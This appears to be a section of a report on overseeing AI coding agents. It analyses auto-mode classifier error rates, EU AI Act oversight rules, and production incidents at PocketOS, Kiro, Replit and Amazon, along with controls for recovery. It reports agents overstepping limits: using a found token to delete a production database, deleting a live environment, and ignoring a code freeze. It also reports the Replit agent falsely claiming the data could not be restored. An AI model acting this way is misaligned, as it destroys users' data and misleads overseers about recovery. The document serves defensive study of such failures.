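If reviewers are too trusting, a company can plant known faults in drafts that the platform will never publish, then tell reviewers which ones they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. Practice may account for part of the gain, and the participants' confidence barely changed. The company could also use the planted faults to measure reviewers' detection rate. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that the presence of an approval button shows very little, so oversight should be judged by such measures, together with time, mental load and how well people recover from errors.

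### Letting a model approve

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, while large companies still had to opt in. As Anthropic describes the original design, read-only actions and edits to files inside the project run unchecked. The classifier checks everything else quickly, leaning towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. If an action is blocked, the agent gets the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

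The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the documents the agent has read, which might contain injected instructions.

Its published error rates depend heavily on the test:

| Test | Cases | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
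| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| The dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests, tested independently | 128 | 81% missed |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for ordinary overstepping, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be between 9% and 30%. In most of these misses, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The problem is again that the scope of the task is unclear, and a second model has no more information about it than the first.

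The 81% figure comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, as reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The test used requests where the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets or risks were not, so the figure is weak evidence of the rate in normal use. Part of the problem was that agents made risky changes by editing project files, which the classifier never checked. That gap could matter a great deal on a production system, where a project file may control a live service.

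The obvious objection is that one model is judging another. In a blog post, Yossi Pik of the security firm Backslash grants that this is better than a tired human reviewer, but argues that a check that works only with some probability needs fixed rules alongside it (Pik, 2026). Two models from the same company may also share blind spots, so that the classifier approves the same mistakes the agent tends to make. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the classifier removes one way for an error to spread, but both models can still misread the same request.

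In Anthropic's test, adding a human reviewer after the classifier would have helped little. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those 116. They would have refused about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. A rested specialist with four minutes might have done much better than a paid tester in the middle of another job, but the study included no such specialists.

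Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what.

Despite its headline figures, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A company can use fixed rules to send hard-to-undo actions to a person and have a classifier screen the rest. With 200 ordinary requests a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier would wrongly block less than one a day on average. However, people would check the agent's work less often. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than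 under the previous default, so an early mistake can have many more consequences before anyone sees it.

### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

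The article requires the measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it operates. It doesn't require human approval of every action or set a minimum detection rate, which leaves room for risk tiers and sampling. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

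These duties probably won't apply to most agents that maintain IT systems. The Act's high-risk category covers AI in certain regulated products and in listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure. The offboarding agent disables accounts after someone else has ended the employment. An agent that helped decide whom to dismiss, or assigned tickets based on individual employees' behavior, would fall under a listed use.

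An amending law in force since July 2026 also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

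## What failed in the recorded incidents, and what limited the damage?

In the best-documented cases of an agent damaging a production system, the damaging action apparently ran without going to a reviewer first. The extent of the damage then depended on which permissions the agent could use and whether anyone could undo its changes.

### PocketOS: a token for web domains that could delete a database

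PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing, the coding agent Cursor was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, quoted in Information Age, the agent ran into a login that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage area at the company's cloud provider, Railway. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

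Nobody had given the agent a login to Railway. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane told critics. The agent found a token that PocketOS had created to add and remove custom web domains, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*. Railway offers tokens that cover a single workspace, a single project or one environment within a project, but this one covered everything in the account. Crane complains that nothing warned him of this when he created the token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

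An agent's effective rights therefore include those of every credential it can find and use, even if the company never meant it to have them. Limiting the agent to carefully chosen tools for the staging job would not have helped if one tool could read that file and another could send a web request.

PocketOS had written safety rules into the project's settings. heise reports that Cursor's own rules forbade destructive commands in Git (a program that tracks versions of code) unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a Git command, so that rule didn't literally apply, and it was only an instruction, not a technical block. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which the press called a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the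 model wrote it afterwards in answer to an angry question. The guess is at least plausible, and a token limited to staging would have made it correct.

Railway's API, the interface that programs use, deleted volumes immediately, while its dashboard, the web page that people use, kept them for 48 hours first. Railway's staff knew about the difference. Eleven days earlier, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post by a customer, described a database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer used the same API call to delete one of them, which held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The post mentions no agent, so a person seems to have made much the same mistake.

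Accounts of what PocketOS lost differ. Crane first reported that the newest usable backup was three months old, because the later ones were in the deleted volume. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab also says the customer has all its data back. But IANS Research's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), dated 4 May, says the company was working from the three-month-old backup with significant gaps. Crane's post is the better evidence, since he had been blaming Railway in public and had no reason to flatter it. IANS Research may be describing the situation before 27 April. Crane's post doesn't establish that every record was recovered, though. PocketOS also had no access to its reservation system for more than 30 hours.

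Railway keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site. The API call had also made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copies Railway used. The employee who answered antjanlaban didn't offer to recover data from either kind of backup, so customers would be unwise to count on the disaster backups for their own mistakes.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API, and Abdelwahab writes that the problem can't recur. That is true of this API call, but an agent that finds the database's password could still erase the records inside a volume without deleting the volume, and the delay wouldn't apply. Railway also offers a connection for agents that leaves no token on the user's disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. This connection helps only if the company also removes the old tokens.

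### Kiro: a repair that deleted the environment

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people said the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon published a sharp rebuttal. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* adds the employees' account of the permissions, and The Stack has a further statement from AWS.

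| Point | Employees, through the Financial Times | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | The agent's choice to delete the environment | User error in setting up access |
| Rights | The agent had the same permissions as the engineer | The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Approval | No second person had to approve | Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default |
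| Extent | 13 hours | A brief interruption to one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions |
| Other cases | At least one more outage involving an AI tool | None at AWS |

The two accounts of the permissions are consistent, because an agent given an engineer's permissions also gets any that the engineer shouldn't have had. Amazon argues that the same fault could have occurred with any tool or by hand. That is true of the permissions, but an engineer asked to fix a small problem would rarely start by deleting a live environment.

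If Kiro asks for approval by default, as Amazon says, then somebody either turned off the approval request or approved the deletion. Locking the setting would prevent the first, and the second calls for better review. Employees said engineers let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that the request was turned off. The disagreement about a second outage is smaller than it looks, because an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

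Neither side explains how the engineers restored the service. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The wording is also unclear about whether the peer reviews each action or only the engineer's access to production.

### Replit: a freeze that existed only in words

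Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days in July 2025 building an application with an agent on Replit, a platform that writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but it still had direct access to the live database during development sessions. According to SaaStr, the agent got empty results from some queries and then ran commands that deleted records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

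The platform could have enforced the freeze by switching the agent to a read-only database login. The hard part of limiting an agent to its task is usually working out which changes a request allows, but a freeze allows none, so software can enforce it without interpreting anything.

The agent then told Lemkin nobody could restore the database. He tried a rollback anyway and got his data back, according to Vanlightly's essay on cleaning up after such errors. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the company had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. He also said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget. The false claim delayed the recovery, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* listing, and it could have done more harm if Lemkin had believed it and started rebuilding. After an accident, a company should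 get its recovery options from the platform's documentation or staff, because the agent's answer may be another guess.

Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases, improving rollback and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent, according to Fortune (2025). The separation matters most because it protects live data even when the agent ignores the user's instructions.

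### Amazon's shop: a person who followed an agent's advice

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in one of them, shoppers could not reach the checkout, their account details or product prices for six hours. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed wrong advice that it had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon doesn't say whether this caused the six-hour outage.

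The tool didn't need permission to change anything, because the engineer made the change. Limiting an agent's permissions can't prevent this kind of failure, and the log would correctly attribute the change to the engineer. An approval gate helps only if the second person checks the advice rather than simply trusting it too. Having the tool show which page it relied on, and when someone last edited that page, would help more. Information Age mentions an internal agent at Meta that triggered a security incident in the same month, but gives no details of the permissions involved or the recovery.

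Accounts differ on what Amazon changed afterwards. According to Roytburg, CNBC obtained internal documents in which a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day programme for 335 important systems, in which engineers must get two reviews before they deploy a change. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The reports and the denial could both be true, because the reported rule applies to every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI.

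The Financial Times also reported that a draft document for an internal meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon's denial concerns the recent incidents, so it doesn't settle whether the deleted reference was right about the earlier ones.

### Delayed deletion

Delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, hides data when someone asks to delete it and erases it only after a set period. Until then, anyone with permission can restore it. Railway (2025) introduced a 48-hour window in August 2025 and extended it to the API on 1 May 2026 (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). In the eight months between, the window covered deletions people made by clicking, but not those made through the API, which scripts and agents use. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires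 every access to be checked, applies to undoing too, so the window should cover every way of deleting data.

The delay is useful only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the delay ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most of the staff are back. The platform should alert a person as soon as the delay starts. The agent also must not be able to skip the delay. On Railway, data cannot be recovered once someone has forced the deletion, according to a staff reply to pig113-collab in *Database lost*.

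That customer, still within the 48 hours, pressed a button labelled "Rollback" and got an empty copy of a workflow tool. Another user explained that the button restores deployments, meaning versions of the running program, but not the database. A company should check what each recovery button restores before it has to use one.

### Backups the agent cannot reach

Delayed deletion doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites. If a faulty repair to the offboarding workflow blanks the end date in 4,000 personnel records, the records are never deleted, so the company needs an earlier copy to restore the dates.

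A backup has to be stored separately from the original and have separate access rights. PocketOS's recent backups were on the same volume as the original data, which Crane says he learned only after the deletion. Moving them to a second volume would not have been enough, because the same token covered every volume in the account. It is safer to give the backup system its own login that can read the production data, and to prevent every production login from deleting the backups.

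The time between backups limits how much work a company can lose in a sudden deletion, and the time it keeps each backup limits how long it has to discover a slow fault. According to Railway's *Backups*, the company keeps daily copies for six days and weekly copies for 27 days. If someone notices ten days after a workflow starts corrupting records, every remaining daily copy contains corrupted records. The newest clean copy is a weekly one made up to seven days before the corruption began, so restoring it could discard as much as 17 days of changes.

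Many databases can recover more data by keeping a log of every change alongside a full copy. In a point-in-time restore, the database starts from the copy and replays the log up to a moment just before the fault. This loses very little if somebody notices the fault at once. If nobody notices for ten days, the restore also discards all the correct changes people made in that time, unless an administrator picks them out and reapplies them.

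### Earlier versions and staged releases

Versioned rollback quickly replaces the live version of a program or workflow with an earlier one, but it usually doesn't undo the bad version's changes to data. Replit lets users move back and forth between saved checkpoints, but warns that rollback doesn't automatically restore the production database, which needs a separate point-in-time restore. Restoring only the program or only the database can cause new faults. For example, if a change renamed a database field and updated the program to match, rolling back only the program leaves it unable to find the field.

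A staged release applies a new version to a small share of the work first. The repaired offboarding workflow could handle one office of 40 people for a week before it handles the whole company. If the workflow wrongly treats an empty end date as a departure, up to 40 people lose their accounts instead of 4,000. A fault can spread through the first group in seconds, so the company also needs a rule that stops the release automatically, for example when one run disables more than two accounts.

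Amazon said of the retail incident that its systems let one team's mistake have a broader effect than it should have had, which supports this kind of limit. But staging does little against a single direct action, such as deleting a volume, and it won't catch a fault that takes months to appear.

### Compensating actions

Some effects have no earlier version to restore, but a new action can offset them. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked this out for databases in "Sagas" (1987). They split a long job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and give each step a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If the job fails after step k, the system runs

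Cₖ, Cₖ₋₁, …, C₁,

so that it undoes the latest step first. The result is seldom exactly the state before the job began, as the offboarding workflow shows.

| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disable the account | Enable it | The hours the employee couldn't work |
| Cancel the licence | Buy it again | The cost, and any settings the vendor has deleted |
| Delete the mailbox | Restore it from a backup | Mail that arrived after the backup |
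| Tell colleagues that the person has left | Send a correction | Everyone has read the first message |

Compensation requires an exact record of what the faulty run did. If the workflow wrongly disabled 30 accounts and correctly disabled two former employees' accounts on the same day, re-enabling every account disabled that day would let the former employees back in. The log has to list each account and its state before the change, and the agent must not be able to edit the log.

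A person should direct the recovery. Abdelwahab observes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. It is safer to stop the run and cancel the agent's credentials before anyone starts restoring data. While PocketOS's database was missing, heise reports, the company manually rebuilt what bookings it could from emails, calendars and the records of Stripe, its payment processor.

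### What nobody can undo

A message can't be undone once the recipient has read it. Disclosed data is worse, because the company may not know who has copied it. If an agent posts a password in a ticket that forty people can read, changing the password prevents further use but doesn't reveal whether anyone used it first. If the agent posts the name of an employee whose departure is still confidential, the company can't make it confidential again. Restoring data doesn't recover lost time either. By the time Railway restored the data, the rental companies had gone more than a day without being able to look up bookings.

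A short holding period can make some of these effects reversible. If the platform queues an agent's outgoing email for ten minutes, someone can still withdraw it, just as they can cancel a pending volume deletion. Designers can also put a workflow's irreversible steps last. The offboarding workflow could disable the mailbox on the day someone leaves and delete it a month later, which gives anyone offboarded by mistake time to report it.

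### Which controls would have helped

The table compares the main controls across the four cases. Most cells are judgements about what would have happened. The columns for Amazon's two cases are the least certain because there is little public information about them.

| Control | PocketOS | Kiro | Replit | Amazon's shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to the agent | Present, and failed | Not reported | Present, and failed | No use: the agent changed nothing |
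| Rights cut to the task | Would have stopped it | Would probably have stopped it | Would have stopped it | No use: the engineer made the change |
| Approval of the exact action | Would have helped if the API required it | Would probably have helped | Would have helped if the database required it | Only if the second person checked the advice |
| Delayed deletion | Would have made the deletion easy to reverse | Unclear | No use if it covered only whole volumes | No use |
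| Backups or restore | Recovered the data | Not reported | Recovered the data | No data loss reported |
| Staged release | No use | Unclear | No use | Might have limited the spread |

Narrower permissions look like the best safeguard in these four cases, partly because three of them are deletions by agents with too much access. Review, tests and staged releases would look better in a set of cases where agents made faulty edits to the workflow they were meant to change.

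### Why these cases give no failure rate

Nobody publishes the number of agent runs on production systems, so we can't calculate a failure rate from these four failures. The cases also can't show whether agents fail more often than people, because similar human mistakes rarely make the news. Antjanlaban's deletion led to a support thread with one reply, while the deletion at PocketOS led to worldwide coverage, an official explanation and a change to the product.

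Whether an incident becomes public depends on who suffered it. Crane and Lemkin both had an audience and chose to tell it what happened. Fortune (2026) quotes a developer named Grigorev who hopes others will learn from his mistakes with a coding agent. Large companies mostly keep quiet. The Stack counts roughly one full public post-mortem a year from AWS, and the Kiro outage became known only because employees spoke to a newspaper. Public cases therefore over-represent sudden, visible losses and probably under-represent slow faults, agents that read what they shouldn't have, and actions that a control blocked before they did any harm.

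Public incident databases have the same gaps and add new errors. The summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), labelled AI-generated, still lists significant data loss and doesn't mention the recovery. The AI Incident Database also reports significant data loss in the Replit case, although Lemkin got his data back. Counting such entries would overstate how much data companies permanently lost.

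Most of the detailed accounts come from people with a stake in who gets blamed. Railway sells hosting and its own agent, Amazon sells Kiro, and Crane had to explain to his customers why their bookings were gone. Their claims about blame deserve caution, but their claims about how the failures happened are easier to check because there is often other evidence. For example, Railway's admission that its API deleted volumes immediately matches what its employee had told antjanlaban before the PocketOS incident. One confirmed case like this is enough to show a company that it should check its own systems for old tokens on developers' machines and deletion calls that take effect immediately.
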